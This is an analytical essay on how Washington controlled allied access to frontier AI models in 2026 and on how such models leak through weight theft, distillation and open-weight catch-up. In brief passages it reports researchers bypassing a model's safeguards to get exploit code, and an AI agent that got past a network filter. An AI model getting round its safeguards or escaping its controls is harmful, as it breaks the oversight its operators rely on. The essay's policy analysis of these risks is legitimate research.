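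The premise also requires an ally to stay friendly for very different lengths of time, depending on its kind of access. An ally with hosted access has to stay friendly only while its account is open. An ally that holds a copy of the model has to stay friendly until the copy is too old to be useful in attacks, which may take a year or two against well-defended networks and longer against neglected ones. Only the ability to produce models resembles a nuclear arsenal, because the laboratories and trained people remain after a change of government. Dalton's warning that an optimist must predict an ally's politics for decades therefore applies to allies that train frontier models, and much less to those that rent them.

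### From Project Glasswing to the June directive

At first a company, Anthropic, decided who could use Mythos Preview, and most allied governments had to ask for access. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and gave the model to about 50 organisations. The named partners were all American and included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* notes that Anthropic had briefed several US agencies beforehand and that the National Security Agency received access.

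By the end of April, Anthropic wanted to raise the number of organisations to about 120. An unnamed official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the White House opposed this because it feared misuse and because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more customers without slowing service for the federal government.

The resistance did not last. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, after working closely with the US government, among others. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 of these countries, which the *Financial Times* got from a person familiar with the matter. Most are US treaty allies, such as Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but India and Switzerland have no defence treaty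 with the United States. Advocates of tight control had wanted to leave out India, among other states. Anthropic says it chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, so alliance membership was at most one consideration.

On the same day, President Trump signed the executive order on advanced AI. It followed months of reported debate in which, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, national security officials' concerns competed with a wish to avoid burdening the industry. The order set up a mild, voluntary scheme that gives the government a head start of up to 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) notes that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and that some people in the industry had wanted 14. The final text also added the commerce secretary to the officials the government consults.

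On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. In early June the company also offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations.

Ten days after the voluntary scheme began, the government issued a binding order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export rules can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. According to Anthropic, the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,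 so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The European Union lost its access within days of the offer.

Anthropic gave a fuller account after the dispute in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If these tests were fair, the directive stopped a German engineer from using an American model for tasks she could have done with a Chinese one.

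Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its account deserves some suspicion. The government may also have been motivated by more than a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Ferren writes that reports of unauthorised people using restricted models had alarmed the White House as well.

### The slow return of access

The directive came days before a Group of Seven (G7) summit. On 16 June, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would keep the most advanced Anthropic models from the other six members. Human Events is a partisan outlet and its account is second-hand, but later events were consistent with it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told the other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*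 (2026) describes attempts at the summit to renegotiate a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the newest models.

Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, describe a letter of 26 June in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". All of them were American. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI was also limiting a preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, so an ally that turned from one company to the other would still have needed the US government's approval.

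The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of talks had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. The company was still negotiating with Washington over when Glasswing partners abroad could have Mythos 5.

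NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July with the dispute over allied access unresolved. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) draws on Politico's reporting to describe European governments that were tired of waiting and had begun to build their own military AI, while the official agenda hardly mentioned the subject. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that allies could have every capability their adversaries have if the allies moved first. Moving first was difficult for governments waiting for an American decision.

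It was also unclear who made the decisions. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, cited two people who said the administration had begun choosing which companies and other organizations could use the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve releases by private companies. Both accounts could be literally true if the government makes requests that companies feel unable to refuse, but an ally would then have no formal decision to appeal.

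The European Union's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 in September, after a wait that Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) put at three months. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on 10 September that the agency was testing the model. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, and a letter that AISI published the same month said that no organisation outside the United States had access to it.

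Mint relayed a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the policy was newer than the official claimed or the US government had applied it unevenly.

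In October the White House reversed course. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) relies on a *Telegraph* story to attribute the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. The *Indian Express* article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in December, which suggests that the arrangement has held so far, at least for OpenAI's models.

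| Who waited | For what | From | Until | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected US organisations | Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June | 14 days |
| The general public | Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
| EU cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 | 12 June | By 10 September | About three months |
| AISI | Some unreleased models | September | About 12 October | About a month |

Closer ties to Washington did not always mean a shorter wait. Ordinary customers in many countries, including some that are not American allies, could use Fable 5 again more than two months before the European Union's agency had Mythos 5. This was partly because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, which gave the government more reason to be careful with it. AISI belongs to one of America's closest intelligence partners, but it still lost access to a new model, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave no explanation.

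### Washington's reasons and its critics

The official who defended the September request said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. This is a sensible worry. Stanciuc reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test. If a foreign institute had run that test first, it might have learned about weaknesses in American networks before their owners did, and even a trusted institute can have a spy on its staff.

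Putting American systems first delays allies' access. Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models are roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. A 30-day wait would use up between an eighth and a third of that lead, and the European Union's three-month wait could have used up all of it. AISI, by contrast, mainly tests models, and its findings help American developers too, so its wait deprived both Britain and the United States of an early warning.

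The second reason was fear of leakage, which the White House had grounds for after the launch of Mythos Preview. A small group of unauthorised people in a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* adds that the company had accidentally published the source code of another product a week or so earlier. Having more customers makes unauthorised access more likely. If each organisation had a hypothetical 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 39% with 50 organisations and 70% with 120.

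But nationality is a poor test of which customers are safe. The first intrusion happened when nearly all the customers were American, and the June directive would have barred a Canadian engineer at Microsoft while admitting an American criminal. A thief could also steal a model directly from its developer. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, told the *Guardian* that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from doing so. Excluding allies closes some routes to the models, but probably not the one a capable intelligence service would choose.

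The third reason was scarce computing capacity, which has no counterpart in the nuclear debate. When an ally uses a hosted model, it occupies chips that an American agency might want at the same moment. This objection seems to have mattered less by June, when about 200 firms had access, and it cannot explain the directive, which left the chips reserved for both models idle. Capacity could become a concern again in a crisis, when every government would want the model at once. An ally that had paid for its own capacity would then be in a better position than one that had only a promise of access.

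Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, objected more to the unpredictability than to any one restriction. It argued on 2 July that the policy changes confused markets and that blocking a model just before its release does nothing to slow development. It also argued that excluding foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with weaker evidence in a shared emergency such as a financial crash.

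Ferren's criticism focuses more on American interests. He thinks AI can favour defenders if as many of them as possible have it, even if some attackers get it too. He also thinks Washington wants its partners to buy American AI instead of Chinese AI, but that they will not rely on a product the US government may withdraw without warning. He would prefer Washington to further restrict China's access to chips. His argument for broad access depends on defenders repairing flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and the backlog of repairs in Glasswing's early results is evidence against that.

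Both critics wrote before the European Union and AISI regained access, so they could not take that into account, but the September request was the sort of sudden change they had complained about. A fixed delay would have met most of Washington's first concern with less damage to trust. A ministry can hire people and schedule repairs if it knows it will receive each model 30 days after the Americans do, but not if the wait might be two weeks or three months.

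### Leverage, and what it costs to use it

Control over access to frontier AI gives Washington a new way to pressure its allies. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes frontier models, chips and data centres as instruments of American influence, used as part of a generally transactional approach to alliances. It also notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again after it lifted the controls.

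It is less clear that Washington used the June ban to put pressure on its allies. By Anthropic's account, the directive concerned a weakness in one company's safeguards, and neither it nor Lutnick's letter, as reported by Bloomberg, included any demands on allied governments. The allies seem more like bystanders to a dispute between the administration and Anthropic, which had already fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Whatever the motive, the allies feared abandonment because they had learned that the US government was able and willing to cut them off in an evening.

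The US government refused to depend on Anthropic in the way its allies were expected to depend on the United States. The Pentagon had objected to a supplier that could decide what its customer did with the model. On 5 June, according to Chatham House, a national security directive required US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology.

The direct damage in June was probably small. The two models had been out for three days, so few customers can have come to rely on them, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The larger effect was on allies' expectations of future cut-offs. An ally should be willing to pay for a fallback up to the cost of a cut-off multiplied by its probability. If a cut-off would cost €10 billion and the ally estimates its chance at 2% a year, a complete fallback is worth €200 million a year. If a surprise ban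 raises that estimate to 20%, the fallback is worth €2 billion a year. Washington can therefore weaken its own leverage by using it once, even briefly, because the ally then has more reason to pay for a fallback.

Real fallbacks may cost more than that. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* reports two estimates of the cost of the European Union's plan for sovereign AI, meaning AI that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The Union's upper estimate is €18 billion, while research for CCIA Europe, a trade body made up mostly of American companies, put the cost at up to €115 billion over ten years. If the plan costs €11.5 billion a year and the annual risk of a cut-off is 20%, a cut-off would have to cost Europe nearly €58 billion to justify the plan as insurance alone. If the €18 billion estimate also covers ten years, that figure falls to €9 billion. The trade body's members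 would lose business to European suppliers, and the Union has a reason to make its plan look affordable, so the true cost may well lie between the two estimates.

There is some evidence of hedging. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, used the June cut-off to argue in *Le Monde* that Europe must build its own models. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with the American system where they could, and added, "We'll build around what we can't." Both men's companies sell alternatives to American models. Narayan had less to gain commercially, but he also argued for Britain to develop more technology of its own in the speech announcing the return of AISI's access, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes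 his reply when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last. He said that a country using somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Spending on sovereign AI is still small. Britain's £500 million fund for AI start-ups might pay for one or two leading models if it were spent on nothing else. Interest in sovereign AI began well before the June 2026 ban. The ban gave supporters of sovereign AI a good argument, but it would be hard to show that the ban alone changed spending much.

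The European Union also hedged less expensively by using another supplier. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said after the ban ended that the Union already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos. A second supplier protects the Union if Anthropic fails or refuses to serve it, but offers little protection from the US government, which in September asked both companies to hold back new models from Britain.

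Many of the same governments were drawing closer to Washington at the time. In late June, while the administration was still withholding Mythos 5 from them, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain, including critical minerals. An EU delegation was also in the United States to arrange regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, although Regnier said European law was not negotiable.

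Joining the group while looking for alternatives is consistent with Snyder's account. A state that fears abandonment can make itself more valuable to its protector, rely less on that protector, or do both. After Suez, Britain did mostly the first and France mostly the second. Membership may also give allies a say in rules that Washington would otherwise set without them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set controls so that everybody applied similar standards.

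Europe's lack of frontier laboratories pushes it in the same direction. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek account of a Politico story, reports that at a meeting in early December, several EU ministers called for an international agreement on controlling advanced AI. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that AI safety concerned only the regions that build the technology. A government that can't train such models may find it easier to influence the rules for them than to develop its own.

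Even an ally that trains its own models would need chips, and in November Washington tightened its controls on them. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a rule intended to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Thailand and Brazil both have defence treaties with the United States, Brazil through the Rio Treaty of 1947. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule also governs what foreign data centres do with the chips after delivery. The rule was aimed at China, and WilmerHale noted on 18 November that it had yet to take effect.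 Under it, however, an ally's data centre could own its chips and still have to follow American rules on who uses them.

Washington depends on its allies for chips as well. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI systems use. This leverage is hard to use, because the Netherlands could not hold back the machines without hurting its own industry and provoking American retaliation. But the dependence still gives Washington a reason to keep its Pax Silica partners reasonably content, and a long cut-off of frontier models would put their goodwill at risk.

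## Whether the spread can stop with allies

Washington withheld new models from its allies in 2026 partly because it feared leaks. Selective sharing assumes that leaks are rare enough for the capability to stay with the allies Washington chose. William Foster doubted in 1965 that the United States could control the spread of nuclear weapons so precisely, even though a nuclear programme needs factories and uranium. A rival that wants an American AI model's abilities can steal the weights, train its own model on the American model's answers, recruit people who know how to build one, get a copy from an ally, or do the research itself. If more allies hold the model, a rival can more easily steal it or get a copy from one of them. This makes almost no difference to the rival's own research, which has recently taken about half a year to catch up.

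### Theft of the weights

If several allies hold copies of a model, thieves need to steal only one. The RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defines five security levels by the attackers that the defences can probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional thieves looking for easy targets, and level 3 stops criminal syndicates and many insiders. Level 4 stops the routine operations of leading intelligence services, and level 5 stops even their top-priority operations. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and thought that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

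An ally worried about China or Russia would want at least level 4. Companies don't publish the details of their defences, because that would help thieves, but the available evidence suggests that the defences fall short of that level. When Anthropic adopted a stronger security standard in May 2025, it did not claim that the standard would stop a state that targeted the company. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of AISI, has since said that AI companies could not keep a hostile state out. The OpenAI agent that got past a network filter in September 2026 is indirect evidence, because a thief copying weights out of a company would have to get past similar barriers.

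Because a model's weights are a large file, their owner can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. If the weights fill a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy everything, and somebody may notice in that time. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. An ally could set the same limit, but it would also need people to watch the traffic. Retraining the model on secret data would also give more of the ally's staff a reason to handle the weights.

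Hosted access usually adds no copy of the model, so it barely changes the risk of theft. But if the supplier puts servers in the ally's country, perhaps for faster service or because the ally's law requires it, there is a second copy to guard, whoever owns it.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer needs only an account, not the strong model's weights. Suppliers look for customers whose questions look like distillation, which is why Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5's answers without telling customers.

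How much a rival gains by distilling a model is disputed. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted in Lebovic (2026), *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, said that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original." Lebovic thinks this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, and gives the cyber skills of GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as a counterexample.

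A later test fits the White House's view better. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and that it never got as far as running code of its own choosing on the target. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain the gap. A distilled model might well imitate common answers better than rare and difficult ones, but a shortage of chips could leave the same weakness in a model that Moonshot had trained without distillation.

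When a model is on public sale, allied governments add very little to the risk that a rival will train on its answers. A Chinese developer can collect answers more easily through a shell company than through the Japanese finance ministry. The ministry adds more risk for a restricted model such as Mythos 5, because its account is one of only a few hundred that a rival could misuse. The risk is higher still once an ally has the weights, because the supplier can no longer count the questions and whoever runs the model can also read the probability it gives to each possible next word. A developer can learn more from those probabilities than from the finished answer alone.

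### What people carry with them

In 1943 Britain, America's closest ally, sent a team of scientists to join the American atomic bomb project. The Americans relied on Britain's judgement that one of them, Klaus Fuchs, was safe. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which probably saved Soviet scientists a year or more. But Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also passed secrets to the Soviet Union from the laboratory at Los Alamos, were Americans. Excluding Britain would have stopped Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass, though neither knew as much as he did.

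The centrifuges that Pakistan used to enrich uranium also came from an allied project. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, an enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had founded, and he took the designs to Pakistan. None of the three governments had meant to share them, and all three are still American allies, but their loyalty did not prevent the leak.

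In AI, the equivalent secrets are training methods. A ministry that rents a model learns how to use it but almost nothing about how to build one. An ally with the weights can study the model's internal design, but the weights don't include the training data or a record of failed experiments. Only joint production gives many more people the knowledge a rival would want. RAND judged this knowledge harder to protect than weights, and engineers who change jobs legally take it with them.

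Rivals may not need much of what leaks from allies. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argued from the quality of Chinese models that competence is already widespread and that computing power may be what matters. If so, a leaked method would help a rival less than it seems. However, a method that halves the computing needed for training has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so losing a very good method would do the most harm when the rival is short of chips.

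### When an ally passes the model on

The risk that an ally will pass on a dual-use AI model starts when the first ally gets a copy. That ally might share the model to protect a neighbour, win a contract or repay a favour, and Washington might not find out. The recipient can then pass it on to others.

Passing on a model does limited damage because the copy soon becomes outdated. If each state that held the current model had a 5% chance per year of passing it to one more state, ten holders would become about eleven after two years. By then the model would no longer be near the frontier, though an ally that trained its own models could also pass on newer ones.

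Limiting the spread to allies also requires that rivals not respond by supplying models to their own friends. Chinese companies already publish model weights that anybody can download, including people in Russia, Iran and Japan. They began well before the disputes of 2026, mostly for commercial reasons, so American sharing can hardly have caused this. China could still respond by giving its friends stronger models than it lets companies publish. But choosing which countries get models a few months behind the frontier now makes little difference, because anyone can download similar ones.

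### Rivals that catch up on their own

The lag of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a rival needs to catch up without a leak. Researchers measure it by taking the best model that anyone can download and finding when a closed model first did as well. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used an index that combines many benchmarks and found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026. For instance, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, a score that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, had found an average lag of three months in October 2025.

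The lag seems to be longer for cyber tasks. In April, the company Lyptus Research estimated it at 5.7 months, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July. The newest estimate, from October, is six to seven months (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

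| Estimate | Date | Kind of ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Lyptus Research | April 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The estimates use different tests, so the table doesn't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Even a single laboratory can get different results from different tests. AISI estimated a lag of four months for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on short tasks and nearly seven months on a long simulated attack, though it considered the second estimate weaker because it had fewer such simulations.

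Even with a short lag, the trailing model can do less today. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts. The gap was smaller in November, when the testing company Vals tested models on two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, reports that an open-weight model from DeepSeek met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met about 81%. In the harder network, where the models had to get from one company into another, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27.

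These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. A Chinese intelligence service may have a better model than any that Chinese companies have published, which would make the real lead shorter than the measured one. American companies also use their newest models internally before release, which would make the real lead longer.

The most recent progress in China required little new infrastructure. In post-training, the second stage of training, developers improve a finished base model with further examples and practice. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post by an Italian software company, quotes Z.ai's August announcement that all the gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training on the same base model. Z.ai's claim doesn't rule out distillation, since answers from a stronger model are useful in post-training, but even distillation doesn't require a copy of an allied government's model.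 In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) then used GLM-5.3 to create working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped.

### How fast the price falls

Better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the efficiency of language-model training doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. An older estimate for image recognition was 16 months. If a model costs $200 million to train today and chip prices do not change, a latecomer training an equivalent in two years would pay about $28 million if efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, $9 million if it doubles every 5.3 months,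 and $56 million if it doubles every 13 months.

Kembery also cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security that had the cost falling a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year, which is nearer the fast end of these estimates. All these figures date from 2024 or earlier, and it is hard to know how well they describe the gains from post-training. The cost of running models has also fallen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier.

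Falling costs need not wipe out the leader's advantage, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They describe an access effect, which lets latecomers train models they could not afford before, and a performance effect, which lets the leader train a stronger model for the same money. If efficiency doubles, a latecomer with $100 million can do what used to cost $200 million, and a leader with $1 billion can do what used to cost $2 billion. The leader still has ten times as much effective computing and will normally discover dangerous abilities first.

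A leader can thus stay ahead for years even though others soon acquire each ability it discovers. This helps defenders only if they act before others acquire the ability. Allies that hold the models barely affect how fast costs fall, unless they train models themselves and publish their methods.

### What the extra holders cost

Since rivals will catch up anyway, a leak costs the alliance only the time that was left. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let each holder of the weights have a 1% chance a month of a leak to a rival, independently of the others, and let the rival catch up unaided after T months. With n holders, the chance that a month passes without a leak is q = 0.99ⁿ. The first month is always exclusive, the second is exclusive with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of exclusive months is

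1 + q + q² + … + q^(T − 1) = (1 − q^T)/(1 − q).

For one holder q is 0.99, and for ten it is about 0.904. If the rival needs 6 months, the expected lead is (1 − 0.99⁶)/0.01, or about 5.9 months, with one holder and (1 − 0.904⁶)/0.096, or about 4.7 months, with ten. If the rival needs 24 months, the expected lead is about 21 months with one holder and 9.5 with ten. The nine extra holders therefore shorten the alliance's expected lead by about one month in the first case and about twelve in the second.

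The longer the lead, the more secrecy is worth. The lags that researchers measured in 2025 and 2026 are much closer to the six-month case, which favours sharing. But the lead might lengthen if chip controls became more effective, or if an American company found a method that others could not easily reproduce. A government that had given copies to ten allies because it believed the lead was six months would then regret it.

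Sharing also increases the amount of useful work done before the rival has the model. With a six-month lead, one holder gets 5.9 months of work from it, while ten holders get a combined 47 months. With a two-year lead, the total rises from 21 months to 95. These totals treat every holder's month as equally valuable and ignore the harm to countries without access, so they somewhat overstate the benefit of sharing.

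Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper that estimates how much a head start helps defenders. The 13 large American firms in the paper, which received Mythos Preview in April 2026, disclosed about 120% more software flaws than a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms would have predicted. A probably fairer comparison, with 26 large firms from outside China, put the gain at about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and it may have chosen those best able to use the model. Even so, a month of exclusive access appears to help a competent defender, and defenders lose some of that benefit with each month that a leak takes away.

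### Holders that are not equally secure

The example assumes that every holder is equally careful. The next table shows that other assumptions give quite different results. Its percentages are invented monthly chances of a leak.

| Holders | Exclusive months if the rival needs 6 | Exclusive months if the rival needs 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier alone at 1% | 5.9 | 21.4 |
| Supplier and nine allies at 1% each | 4.7 | 9.5 |
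| Supplier at 1%, nine allies at 0.2% each | 5.6 | 17.7 |
| Supplier at 1%, one ally at 10% | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| Supplier alone at 10% | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| Supplier at 10%, nine allies at 1% each | 3.9 | 5.6 |

One careless ally shortens the lead more than nine allies that are as careful as the supplier. Suppose that one of ten holders has a 10% chance of leaking the model each month, the others each have a 1% chance, and a rival needs 24 months to build its own. The alliance can then expect 5.6 months of exclusive access. Removing the careless holder raises this to 10.2 months, while removing five careful ones raises it only to 7.2. A supplier that wants to protect its lead should therefore address its least careful ally before limiting the number of allies.

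The supplier may be the least secure member of the group. A company has thousands of employees and customers, and it needs the weights on many machines at once. An ally's defence ministry could keep its copy on a small network with no outside connection, so a leak rate of 0.2% a month for an ally isn't absurd. If the supplier leaks at 10% a month, its lead is short with or without allies, and sharing with nine careful allies shortens a two-year lead by 3.6 months, rather than the 12 months it would with a more secure supplier. American officials who accept Irving's view of the companies' security therefore have less reason to object to sharing with careful allies than officials who think the companies are secure.

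The independence assumption is also doubtful. An intelligence service has a limited number of skilled people, however many targets there are. If it could mount only one serious operation at a time, it would be no more likely to steal the weights from ten equally secure holders than from one. More holders would still help it, because it could choose the easiest target, and the alliance would be about as secure as its weakest member.

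### Why a copy is not yet power

A leak matters less if the new holder can't do much with the model. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that who adopts a military innovation, and how quickly, depends on what it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required new kinds of training and command, so few navies mastered them, although their general design was well known. Suicide bombing is cheap, but established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, because it did not fit how they were organised.

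On this theory, organisation is the main obstacle because a stolen model costs little. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) makes a similar point about the Firefox attacks. An attacker who has the exploit must still set up a website, get the victim to visit it, avoid discovery and make use of the stolen files. Earlier in the autumn, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview. He considered GLM-5.3 about as strong, and more than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public sign of disaster.

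By 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he admitted that he had become nervous about it after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that people had begun calling "Black October". Many of the disclosures probably came from defenders finally finding old flaws. Lambert has the same difficulty as Waltz did with nuclear accidents, since a few quiet weeks are little evidence about a risk that may take longer to appear.

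Horowitz's theory is least reassuring about China, which already has large hacking organisations with trained staff and chosen targets. They would use a better model in work they already do every day. A small state or a new criminal group would have more to learn, although a new group would also have fewer habits to change. The difficulty of adoption therefore slows the spread of power mostly among actors that were already less dangerous.

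Computing capacity limits the scale at which a government can use these models more than its access to them. Help Net Security reports that a median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra against the Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Such a run cost $168, so a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, which any intelligence service can afford. Open-weight models are cheaper still. In the Vals tests, an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

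A shortage of chips would especially hinder a thief searching for new flaws across all the software that the allies use. If the allies can run twenty times as many copies of the model as the thief, they can examine far more programs and will usually find a given flaw first, though they must still repair it. The thief would also need a great many chips to train a successor. Controlling chips can therefore reduce the harm from a leaked model.

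Allies also need money, organisation and chips to make use of a frontier model. A small ally without them might get little out of its copy of the model for a year or more, while a Chinese intelligence service that stole that copy could start using it within days.

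## Why civil and military uses are hard to separate

The United States would worry less about leaks if it could give allies a version of a frontier model that protected their hospitals but was useless to an attacker. Some technologies can be separated this way. For example, a country can buy cargo ships without buying warships. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask why civil and military uses are easier to separate in some technologies than in others, and how this affects whether states are likely to agree to limit them. Almost every technology has both kinds of use, so calling one "dual use" explains very little. Vaynman and Volpe think two more specific properties matter.

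### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military form of a technology from the civil one. It depends on whether the two forms look different, are made differently and operate in different places, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. Battleships were easy to tell from civil ships on all four counts. They had heavy guns and armour, shipyards built them to special designs, and converted merchant ships were poor substitutes.

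Integration is how deeply a technology is built into a state's economy and armed forces. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. When integration is high, inspectors see more than they came to check. For example, an inspector looking for armed drones in a civilian drone factory might also learn trade secrets, weaknesses that other military drones share, and how many drones the country could build in a war.

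States need closer inspections to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Those inspections reveal more secrets if the technology is also highly integrated into the military and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail most often where both problems occur together, which they call the dead zone.

| Civil and military forms | Uses | Main obstacle | Example | Outcome |
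|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few | None from the technology itself | Long-range missiles from 1970 | Limits, at first without inspections |
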